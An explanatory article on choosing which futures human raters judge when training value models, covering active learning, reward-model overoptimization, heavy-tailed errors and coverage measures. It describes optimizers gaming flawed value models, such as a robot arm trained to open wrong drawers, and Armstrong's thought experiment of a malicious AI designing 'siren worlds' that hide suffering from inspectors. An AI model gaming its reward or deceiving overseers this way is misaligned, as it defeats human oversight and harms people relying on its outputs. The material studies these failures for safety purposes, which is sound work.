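# Choosing which possible futures to show human raters when training a value model

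## What a value model is and what it means to choose a query

A value model is a learned function that takes in a future and returns a number estimating how good human judges would find it. A future is any outcome or course of events that someone can describe or simulate, such as a robot opening a drawer, a chatbot's reply, or ten years of a country's history. People judge some futures, a training program fits the function to their judgments, and the function then scores futures that nobody has looked at. Engineers build value models because a machine searching for good plans may compare millions of outcomes, more than any panel of people could judge.

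Most of what researchers know about value models comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard technique for training chatbots, where they are called reward models. A query is the future, or pair of futures, that a human rater is asked to judge, and the rater's answer is a label. Labels cost money, so every project has a query budget, the number of labels it can afford. That budget covers only a tiny fraction of the possible futures, so someone has to choose which ones to show raters. The choice matters more when the value model is used with an optimizer, which is any process that searches for futures the model scores highly.

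### Fitting scores to choices

Raters could give each future a mark out of ten, but people find it hard to keep such marks consistent. So projects commonly show two futures and ask which is better. To turn those choices into scores, they mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two futures. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

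Suppose ten raters compare futures A and B, and eight prefer A. Ten more compare B and C, and six prefer B. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make these answers most probable. Odds of 8 to 2 put A ahead of B by ln 4, or about 1.39 points, and odds of 6 to 4 put B ahead of C by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.79. The fitted model predicts that 86% of raters would prefer A to C, even though no rater compared those two.

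Adding 100 to all three scores would change none of these predictions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A value model trained this way therefore has no natural zero. It can rank a mild disaster above a severe one without indicating whether either is acceptable.

Real value models compute a future's score from its features, usually with a neural network, so they can score futures that raters haven't judged. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, and training sets the weights. Because all futures share the same weights, labels on some futures affect the scores of others. But if both futures in every pair have the same amount of political freedom, the raters' answers contain no information about the weight on freedom, however many pairs they judge. The basic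 formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying scale, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the scores.

### Where queries come from

The easiest way to choose queries is to have raters judge a random sample of the behavior that a robot or chatbot already produces in training. The labels then cover whatever behavior is ordinary for that system. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), most work in the field draws its queries from behavior that training has already produced.

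A project can also gather a large pool of unlabeled futures and pick from it. A program gives each candidate an acquisition score, a number used to rank candidates by how useful their labels should be, and raters see the highest-ranked ones. This method can only select futures that are already in the pool.

Generating queries to order removes the limit. A program writes or simulates a new future because a label on it would be informative, whether or not that future would have turned up otherwise. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes how this can go wrong. In 1992 Baum and Lang trained a neural network to read handwriting and had it generate images for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that people couldn't recognize as any character.

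Active learning means using earlier labels to choose the next query, in the hope that each chosen label will be as informative as several random ones. For example, futures might be arranged on a line from little surveillance to a lot, with a rater who accepts everything up to some point and rejects everything beyond it. Locating that point to within 1% takes on the order of a hundred labels if queries are random, but about seven if each query is the midpoint of the range where the point could still be. In general, the number of labels needed falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error.

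Most problems are harder than this one, which has a single dimension, a perfectly consistent rater, and a sharp boundary that is known to exist. Settles reports that with linear classifiers in more dimensions, the saving in labels can disappear in the worst case. Measured gains tend to be more modest. On a toy set of 400 points in two overlapping clusters, a classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 random labels and 90% with 30 chosen ones. In distinguishing baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random labels and 81% with chosen ones. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* put the possible saving at 80% of labeling cost. They also describe a driving simulator in which the car learned to follow its lane after 30 chosen comparisons and to avoid collisions after 70.

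The evidence for active learning is also mixed. Settles cites experiments in which it needed more labels than random sampling, and suspects that failures go unpublished. Kaufmann and colleagues note that random selection has been competitive in some well-known RLHF studies, and they say it is still an open question which acquisition score suits which problem.

### A rare case that common cases cannot replace

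Choosing queries carefully saves labels, but it can also teach a value model things it cannot learn from common cases, however many are labeled. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) shows this with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading down a track and the driver can switch it to another. Under one candidate value system, consequentialism, the driver should hit as few people as possible, while under another, deontology, the driver must not steer the train into anyone.

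| Situation | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| People on the current track, nobody on the other | Switch | Switch |
| Nobody on the current track, people on the other | Stay | Stay |
| A few people on the current track, more on the other | Stay | Stay |
| Many people on the current track, a few on the other | Switch | Stay |

Suppose nearly everything that happens on this railway falls in the top three rows. A million labels from those rows would fit both value systems perfectly, so they give no basis for choosing between the two. One reliable label from the bottom row would. The bottom row belongs to what Settles calls the region of uncertainty, the cases on which two models disagree although both fit every label collected so far.

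If the situation in the bottom row comes up once in 10,000 situations, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Reddy and colleagues therefore built a method, ReQueST, that generates such queries. The example makes the task look easier than it is, because it starts with exactly two rival value systems, both written down, so anyone can work out which question separates them. For the future of a society, nobody has a complete list of the rival value systems, and the case that would separate them may be one nobody has thought of.

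### Right on average, or never badly wrong

Suppose training settles on the wrong value system. On that railway the value model still agrees with the rater in 9,999 situations out of 10,000, and by the usual test it is excellent. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model is for. One aim is to predict raters well on average, which means keeping this quantity small:

average error = mean of |model's score − true score|, over futures as they ordinarily occur

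The other aim is to have no badly overrated future anywhere an optimizer can reach:

worst overrating = largest value of (model's score − true score), over all reachable futures

A value model can have a tiny average error and still lead an optimizer to a terrible future. Suppose a million futures have true scores between 0 and 10, and the model scores all of them correctly except one terrible future, worth 0, which it scores at 11. The average error is 0.000011, but an optimizer that searches all the futures for the highest score will pick the terrible one every time. Underrating a future is usually less dangerous than overrating one, because it typically just makes the optimizer pass over a good future, while overrating makes the optimizer more likely to pick a bad one. Researchers call it overoptimization when an optimizer pushes the model's score up while true value stalls or falls.

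A milder version of this occurred in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a value model that scores camera images. The value model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But most failures were easy to tell from successes because the arm achieved very little. When successes were compared only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%. Those attempts made up only about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the average.

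Training against the value model then raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the researchers trained the same robot on the simulator's own record of whether the task was done, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings hardly changed. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer openings went from 8% of trials to 24%. Success rose in every case, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The optimizer had found a kind of outcome that the value model overrated and that made up a minority of the test set. Opening the wrong drawer does little harm, but the same mechanism can operate when the harm is large. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues showing that low prediction error does not guarantee a good outcome after optimization.

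The two aims call for different queries. A standard recommendation in active learning is to favor queries that resemble many other cases over outliers, because a label on an outlier provides little information about most of the data. This is sensible for average accuracy but can be exactly wrong for the second aim, since an optimizer may choose a strange future that resembles nothing else.

### What researchers have tried it on

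RLHF studies cover chatbot answers, generated images, video games, simulated control tasks and robots. Many of them use no human raters. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that collecting human feedback is troublesome, so researchers often have a program answer the queries from a known scoring rule. Reddy and colleagues did this in all three of their test problems, which were handwritten digits, navigation on a flat map and a car-racing game. Because the true score is known, researchers can measure how far off the value model is. Using a program also avoids the fatigue, confusion and disagreement that come with human raters.

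No published study appears to have trained a value model on human judgments of whole-society futures and chosen the queries for what the model would learn from them. The closest is *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), which used stories of about 340 words on harms from generative AI in the United States roughly five years ahead. Members of the public rated the stories for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. One set had 234 stories with six or seven raters each, and a second had 18 stories and 109 raters.

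Barnett and colleagues rewrote the instructions to an existing language model until its ratings tracked these human ones, rather than fitting a function to them as described above. On the 18 stories, the correlation reached 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility. Individual raters hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.07 on the larger set, where 1 would be full agreement. Both results can hold because each of the 18 stories had about 36 ratings, and averaging that many cancels much of the noise. But the low agreement suggests that stories about society need far more labels each than the driving simulator's 70 comparisons would lead one to expect, and 18 stories is a small sample for testing the model's ratings.

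The study's optimizer was a genetic algorithm, which breeds new combinations from the best earlier ones. It searched for the sets of policies that most reduced predicted harm. For political manipulation alone, there were about two billion possible sets. When Barnett and colleagues left expert cost estimates out of the score, 67% of runs chose at least one policy that an expert had called legally or technically unworkable. This is only weak evidence that the optimizer exploited a blind spot, because 9 of the 31 policies in the political manipulation case were unworkable, and ten picked at random would nearly always include one. But the figure does show that the public's harm ratings didn't steer the search away from unworkable policies. The ratings also covered only harm, so a high score meant a less harmful future, not necessarily a good one.

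Other work comes close to this. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the queries are pairs of described states of the world, but language models choose between them, so the fitted scores describe the models' values. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators judge an AI's answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. The simulation does show a future, but only the future of one conversation. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) is the closest in ambition. It proposes letting a society, or a representative group of experts, experience simulated future events through films, audio stories or virtual reality, and measuring how good or bad the experience feels from moment to moment.

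## How an optimizer finds the futures nobody judged

An optimizer can pick a terrible future even when the value model is accurate on average. The danger is greatest among futures unlike any that raters have judged. Random sampling rarely turns up these futures, but a search for the highest score often does, because the model's errors tend to be largest where it has the fewest labels.

### Ten options in a thousand

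Suppose a value model scores 1,000 options whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters have judged many options like 990 of these, so the model's error on these covered options has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The other ten are unlike anything raters have seen, and the model's error on them has a standard deviation of 5. The model scores options too low as often as too high, and its errors are unrelated to true value.

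A randomly picked option is uncovered 1% of the time. The average size of the model's error is 0.43, compared with 0.40 if all 1,000 options were covered. The correlation between score and true value is 0.82 instead of 0.89. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal a problem.

The optimizer picks the option with the highest score. Scores of covered options have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, and the highest of 990 such scores is typically about 3.6. Scores of uncovered options have a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, so each one has roughly a 24% chance of beating 3.6. There are ten uncovered options, so the chance that one of them scores highest is about 93%.

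The winner is usually a poor choice. When true values and errors both follow independent bell curves, an option's expected true value is its score multiplied by this fraction:

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

| | Typical score | Fraction | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best covered option | 3.6 | 1/1.25 = 0.80 | 2.9 |
| Uncovered option that comes first | 8.2 | 1/26 = 0.038 | 0.32 |

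The optimizer's pick is worth 0.50 on average, including the 7% of cases in which a covered option wins, although the list contains an option worth about 2.9. When an uncovered option wins, it has a 37% chance of being worse than the average option.

Searching less would have worked better. With 100 options, one of them uncovered, the optimizer picks the uncovered option only about 29% of the time, and its pick is worth about 1.7 on average. Searching 1,000 options with the same proportion uncovered cuts that average by more than two thirds.

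The example also shows how much the choice of queries can matter. If labeling an option reduces its error to 0.5, labeling the ten uncovered options solves the problem, whereas ten labels placed at random would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The overrated options in that example are accidents. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a search through whole futures could turn up something worse. He imagined a secretly malicious AI that must design future worlds for people to inspect and approve or reject. The AI would design a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering. People would inspect it using their values, follow-up questions, summary statistics and clever checks. But a whole future is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria, so the AI would have plenty of room to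 hide things.

The argument doesn't depend on the AI, because siren worlds, if they are possible, are already among the futures that an unrestricted search would go through. Good worlds may outnumber them, since a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it, but Armstrong described a second danger, which he called marketing worlds. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspector, though it need not hide any evil. Its inhabitants might do little besides announce their happiness in case someone is watching, which happy people don't normally do. Armstrong compared a society of happy people living freely with a society of puppets that can act out any feeling on command. If an outside observer announces in advance how it will score the societies, the puppets' owner can more easily get a high score.

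He concluded that the worlds ranked highest under any inspection criteria will be marketing worlds, and possibly siren worlds. Adding another check changes the ranking, but the search then favors worlds that pass that check too. This is a thought experiment that nobody has tested on descriptions of societies, and it assumes a search thorough enough to reach such worlds.

Armstrong's remedies all weaken the search. One is satisficing, which means choosing at random among the worlds that meet a good-enough standard. Worlds built to impress should be rare among these. Another is to search fewer worlds. A random thousand would almost certainly contain no siren world, but probably no good world either, and he guessed that finding a good one would take a search of at least a trillion. He also suggested considering only the roughly 33.6 million futures that could follow from 25 real yes-or-no decisions.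 That works only if none of the decisions switches on an AI that is trying to pass the inspection.

Armstrong argued that the size of the search matters because a single siren world would take first place, and a smaller search is less likely to include one. He was replying to a commenter who objected that narrowing the search doesn't change the odds, since siren worlds make up the same fraction of a random subset, on average, as of all worlds. Suppose 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^101 worlds should contain about ten acceptable ones, with a chance of about 1 in 10^19 of including a siren or marketing world. A search of 10^121 worlds should contain about ten siren or marketing worlds, and one of them would win. These numbers are invented, and because nobody knows how rare either kind of world is, nobody knows when to stop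 searching.

The reader and Armstrong then disagreed about whether the top-ranked world would be bad. A criterion can rank the wrong world highest without that world being worse than average. The reader argued that if the criterion is the best available estimate of value, its top choice is still the best bet. Armstrong answered that maximizing one thing takes resources from others, so the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

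In the 1,000-option example, the top-scored option has an expected true value of 0.50, which is slightly better than a random option. An option that scores 3 is a better choice, with an expected true value of about 2.3. Satisficing, here choosing at random among all options that score above 2, gives about 1.8, so it helps even when no world is deceptive. The threshold has to be modest, because nearly every option that scores above 5 is uncovered.

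### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on how harder search affects chatbots. As in many such studies, a program stood in for the human raters. This large "gold" model, whose scores counted as true value, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller value models on 90% of these labels and then optimized a chatbot against each value model. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the value model picks one, and reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself.

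They measured optimization pressure by KL divergence, which indicates how far the optimized chatbot has moved from the base model:

KL = sum over answers x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the base model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization. The result is 0 if optimization changes nothing. For best-of-N it is approximately ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

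Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true value under best-of-N followed this curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the value model. At first the gain grows in proportion to d. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where KL is four times as large as at the peak. The value model's own score rises throughout. The researchers chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger value models and more labels gave better results and less overoptimization.

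Even a perfect value model would give gains that grow only with the square root of KL, because the best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, and KL for best-of-N is close to ln N when N is large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 KL) when true values follow a bell curve. They also repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters instead of 6 billion, and found that the peak rises very slowly with the number of labels.

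Other work has found the same pattern in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to training methods that use preference labels without a separate value model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that true value rose and then fell under best-of-N, but kept improving when the researchers subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger N increasingly favored actions whose scores were too high.

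Evidence from human raters mainly covers weak optimization. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. For KL up to 0.1, a square-root term plus a small correction predicted the gains better than simpler formulas did. The method makes no prediction about strong optimization.

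A small KL doesn't guarantee safety, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with an imperfect score. Between training steps 15 and 45, KL rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007, but accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while the score went up. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a small change in behavior can cause this if the base model is already close to something the value model overrates.

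### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Gao and colleagues attributed the falling half of the curve mainly to the value model's failures on answers unlike those it had trained on. Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. If true values and errors follow independent bell curves, and the errors have the same spread everywhere, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so more search brings smaller gains than the scores suggest but doesn't lower the true value on average.

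*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that much depends on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error distribution can be light-tailed, like a bell curve, or heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

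Suppose a future scores 10, and the score is its true value plus an error. If both come from bell curves centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10, so the high score is good evidence of a good future. But if the error is heavy-tailed, with the probability of an error larger than x falling as 1/x³, a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. The high score is then evidence of one enormous error and almost no evidence of high true value.

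Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of this. With independent light-tailed errors and no upper limit on true value, selecting for ever higher scores makes expected true value grow without limit. When the errors have a much heavier tail than true value, expected true value falls back to the base model's average, so the search brings no improvement.

Heavy tails also defeat the common precaution of penalizing an optimizer for moving far from the base model. With the 1/x³ errors, an optimized system could behave just like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and otherwise produce something that scores above a million. This would raise its average score by at least about 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, and true value would hardly change. With bell-curve errors, the same behavior would require a KL divergence of about five million.

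*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed best-of-N when true value has an upper limit. With bell-curve errors, true value keeps improving toward the limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, an intermediate case in which the tails shrink exponentially, it levels off. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average, though this can be slow. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors produced clear declines, but some errors with tails only slightly heavier than a bell curve's did not.

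Kwa and colleagues examined two chatbot value models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. These results are reassuring about tails but leave Gao's falling curves unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are not independent of true value. In the drawer experiment, for example, all the attempts the robot's value model overrated were failures.

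Even when extreme errors are rare, an optimizer can still select bad futures if the largest errors occur on them. Gui and colleagues proved that when errors follow a bell curve whose spread varies between answers, the most extreme scores come from the answers with the widest spread. If those answers are bad, enough search does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation, true value declined even though the value model had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

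Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline sets in for questions with right and wrong answers. They assume that the scores of each kind follow a bell curve, that right answers score higher on average, and that wrong answers have more spread-out scores. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

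N = exp( (gap between the averages)² / (2 × (difference between the standard deviations)²) )

With a difference of 0.3, that is about 260 candidates for a gap of 1 and about 4.5 billion for a gap of 2. Their data had 10,000 answers for each math or programming problem. Right answers did score higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often had the wider spread.

### Reasons for less alarm

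That formula also shows that a flawed value model can be safe in practice, since few systems compare 4.5 billion candidates. Many errors are also harmless. Wahi notes that if a model overrates everything by the same amount, best-of-N search does no damage at any N, because the ranking doesn't change.

Clear failures also seem rare at modest levels of search. Gui and colleagues tested 13 value models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. In the worst case, picking the highest-scoring of the 32 answers gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking one at random.

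According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful even with heavy-tailed errors if true value has a heavier tail. This might apply to the futures of societies, some of which could be enormously better than others, but nobody has measured either tail. Best-of-N is also a fairly gentle optimizer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of score distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, best-of-N avoids the worst case, in which scores become extremely high while KL stays near zero.

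These points justify confidence only up to the amount of search that someone has tested. Gui and colleagues show that a search of N candidates mostly tests the top 1/N of scores. If the value model goes wrong only in its top 0.1%, the problem will hardly show up until N is around 1,000, so a test with 32 answers would probably miss it. The largest search in Gao's experiment used 60,000 candidates, while the policy study by Barnett and colleagues had about two billion possible sets of policies for a single type of harm. In a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, optimizing over a large space of outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe.

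## Describing the space of futures and measuring how much of it is covered

In the example of 1,000 options, we knew which ten were unlike anything raters had judged. With real futures, someone has to work that out, and the answer depends on how they describe a future. Two countries with the same income, population and climate look alike in a table of those statistics, even if one is a dictatorship. Coverage is how well the labeled queries represent the futures that matter, and measuring it requires first choosing how to describe a future.

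Researchers have at least three descriptions to choose from, each with its own measure:

| A future is... | Coverage is... |
|---|---|
| a choice of one level for each attribute on a list | the share of level combinations that appear among the labeled futures |
| a point in a space where similar futures lie close together | the largest distance from any future to the nearest labeled one (smaller is better) |
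| something a generator produces with a certain probability | the share of the generator's output that is like some labeled future |

### A grid of attributes

Suppose analysts describe each future by ten attributes, such as income, surveillance and press freedom, and give each attribute four levels. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible futures. A rater who judged one a minute for eight hours every day would need about six years to judge them all.

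A much shorter list can still show every pair of levels together, such as heavy surveillance with a free press. Ten attributes with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so the list has to show 720 combinations. A single future shows 45 of them. Engineers who test software call such a list a covering array. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) tabulates the smallest known ones, and the list for this case has 24 futures.

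| What the list must show | Number of combinations | Smallest possible list |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 720 | 19 to 24 futures |
| Every three levels | 7,680 | 76 to 112 |
| Every four levels | 53,760 | 304 to 508 |

The lower number in each range is a proven lower bound, and the upper one is the length of the shortest list that mathematicians had found. They know the exact minimum only in special cases, such as pairs of two-level attributes (Grömping, 2026, *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*).

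Random choice does worse. Twenty-four random futures would miss about 153 of the 720 pairs of levels, though about 100 would miss only one on average. The tables assume that any level can be combined with any other, but some combinations make no sense in real societies, such as universal internet access without electricity. Analysts have to work around these.

A project that already has labels can measure what they cover. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, give an example with four tests of a system that has four yes-or-no settings. The tests include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. But only two of the six pairs of settings appear in all four combinations, so coverage by this stricter measure is 33%. For groups of three settings, the stricter measure gives 0%. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a set of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software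 with 82 settings. Engineers had written the tests carefully, but without aiming to cover combinations, and 18% of the pairs of settings had at least one combination missing.

### Judgments that depend on three attributes at once

Covering pairs works well for software because most faults involve only one or two settings. Kuhn and colleagues note that larger combinations reveal few additional faults. A single crash is enough to expose a fault, but a single label does not show what each attribute in a future is worth. A value model that gives every level of the ten attributes its own weight has 30 weights to learn, too many to determine from 24 labels. Adding an adjustment for every pair of levels raises the total to 435.

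Judgments about societies may also depend on three or more attributes together. A list of 24 futures can show at most 24 of the 64 combinations for any three four-level attributes. A smaller example shows how this can go wrong. Five futures are enough to show every pair of values for four yes-or-no attributes, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that no shorter list will do. Suppose raters score the five like this:

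| Surveillance | Elections | Independent courts | Free press | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |

A value model that adds up one weight per attribute can fit these scores perfectly. It gives 2 points each to elections, courts and the press, and 1 point to surveillance, perhaps because surveillance reduces crime. No other weights fit. The model therefore gives a society with surveillance and none of the other three a score of 1, which is higher than the score it gives a society with none of the four.

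Suppose raters tolerate surveillance only while at least two of the three checks on power (elections, courts and a free press) remain, and would give a score of −9 to a surveillance society with fewer than two. The list includes surveillance with each check missing on its own, but never with two missing at once, so the labels contain no sign of the danger.

Philosophers have long argued about whether the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. In 1903 G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes where it does not. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

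*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticizes a common kind of argument in ethics that assumes the moral effects of separate factors add up. A philosopher describes two cases that differ in one factor, asks whether one is morally worse, and draws a general conclusion about that factor. In James Rachels's well-known example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and drowns while he watches. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Kagan objected that a factor can make no difference in one setting and a large difference in another.

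When the futures in a query differ in only one attribute, it can be easy to assume that raters would value that attribute the same way in other settings. If raters compare two democracies, one with surveillance and one without, their answers indicate how they value surveillance in a democracy. Learning how they value it under a dictator requires another query.

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz argues that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, as long as those features are ones people value for their own sake. On this view, surveillance was the wrong attribute to list. Raters may really care about fear and abuse of power, and if the grid included those, the scores might add up again. That would make a simple value model safer, but only if someone can name the right features and describe them to raters.

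A grid can also lose the order of events. A country that is poor for 50 years and then rich for 50 has the same totals as one that is rich first and then poor. According to *Well-Being and Time*, a good life would be just a string of good years only if well-being were additive. The question of whether well-being adds up over time also arises for the history of a society.

### Distances between futures

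An embedding avoids the need for a list of attributes. A neural network turns each future into a point, usually a list of hundreds of numbers, so that futures it treats as similar lie close together. One measure of coverage is then the covering radius:

covering radius = largest distance from any future in the pool to its nearest labeled future

Suppose 98 of 100 futures lie between 0 and 1 on a line, including one at 0.5, and the other two lie at 5 and 9. If we label three futures at random, all three come from the 98 about 94% of the time. The radius, meaning the greatest distance from any future to its nearest label, is then at least 8. Labeling the futures at 0.5, 5 and 9 cuts the radius to 0.5, but does little for average accuracy because two of the three labels go to 2% of the futures.

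*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) uses this measure to choose which images to label. The paper calls this task core-set selection, which means finding a small set of examples that trains a model nearly as well as the whole pool. A simple method is to keep adding the image farthest from everything chosen so far. The resulting radius is never more than twice the smallest possible for that number of images.

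They proved that the model's average error over the pool is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. An extra label improves this guarantee only if it reduces the radius. The proof assumes the model fits its labels perfectly and nearby images tend to have similar labels. On three image collections, their method beat random choice and every other method they tried, although it was less effective with 100 kinds of image than with 10. Labeling cluster centers did poorly, which they attribute to missing unusual images.

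Under similar assumptions, a small radius also limits how much the model can overrate any single future. If the model's score and the true score each change by at most 2 points per unit of distance, and the model is right about every labeled future, then its score for any future within 0.5 of a labeled one is off by at most (2 + 2) × 0.5 = 2 points. An optimizer can't exceed this limit by searching harder, as long as it stays within that distance of a labeled future.

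The assumption that ratings change smoothly across the embedding space is much harder to defend for futures than for photographs. Adding "nobody is allowed to leave" to a 340-word story may barely change its embedding but completely change raters' verdict. Armstrong's siren worlds are an extreme case, because they are designed to resemble good worlds.

The radius also covers only futures in the pool, and sometimes not all of those. A refined version of Sener and Savarese's method can leave out up to one image in 10,000 so that a few odd images don't distort the choice. That makes sense for recognizing photographs, but an optimizer can exploit a single overrated outlier. Distance can also help create new queries, as in ReQueST's novelty score, which favors futures unlike the ones raters have already judged.

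### How often a generator produces each future

Analysts can also weight each future by how likely a generator, such as a language model, is to produce it. The probability of an exact text is little use for this. If each word of a 340-word story had a one-in-ten chance, the story would have a probability of 10^−340, and each of its many paraphrases would be similarly unlikely. So analysts first have to sort the outputs into kinds, using a grid or an embedding. Coverage is the total probability of the kinds that include a labeled future.

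Suppose raters have judged every kind of future except one, which the generator produces once in 1,000 tries. The labels then cover 99.9% of its output. If another generator produces that kind one time in five, the same labels cover only 80% of its output. Optimization also changes how often each kind comes up, and the missing kind may then come up nearly every time. Measuring coverage on the base model alone can therefore be very misleading. A later section gives a coverage factor for optimized models.

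### How policy analysts choose a few scenarios

Policy analysts can simulate thousands of futures, but officials have time to consider only a few. Scenario discovery, described by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert (2010), picks those few by looking for policy failures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan et al., 2015) defines a scenario in this method as a set of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

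Analysts run a simulation many times with different inputs and mark the runs they are worried about. A program then looks for a simple rule, such as "fuel prices above this level and demand growth above that one," that picks out many of the marked runs and few others. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a slice from the edge of an input's range.

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, repeats an example from Bryant and Lempert in which 89 of 882 runs were cases of interest. The first rule the program found restricted six inputs and picked out 45 runs, all of them cases of interest. In scenario discovery, coverage means the share of cases of interest that a rule captures, so this rule's coverage was 45 of 89, or 51%. Capturing the other 44 cases would take further rules.

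The same method could sort thousands of simulated futures into a few types worth showing to raters. But analysts first have to define failure, for example as a water shortage or a cost overrun. If failure means a future that raters would hate, analysts need raters' labels before they can use the method.

If analysts choose scenarios only because a policy fails in them, the scenarios may also be too similar. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) looked for small sets of diverse scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses. They tried this on climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding one criterion at a time to see how each changed the selection.

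Experts don't always produce diverse scenarios on their own. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, found that the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios were less diverse than they could have been. Carlsen and Talebian later found that the scenario sets they assessed were relatively diverse, but suggested that larger sets may add redundancy.

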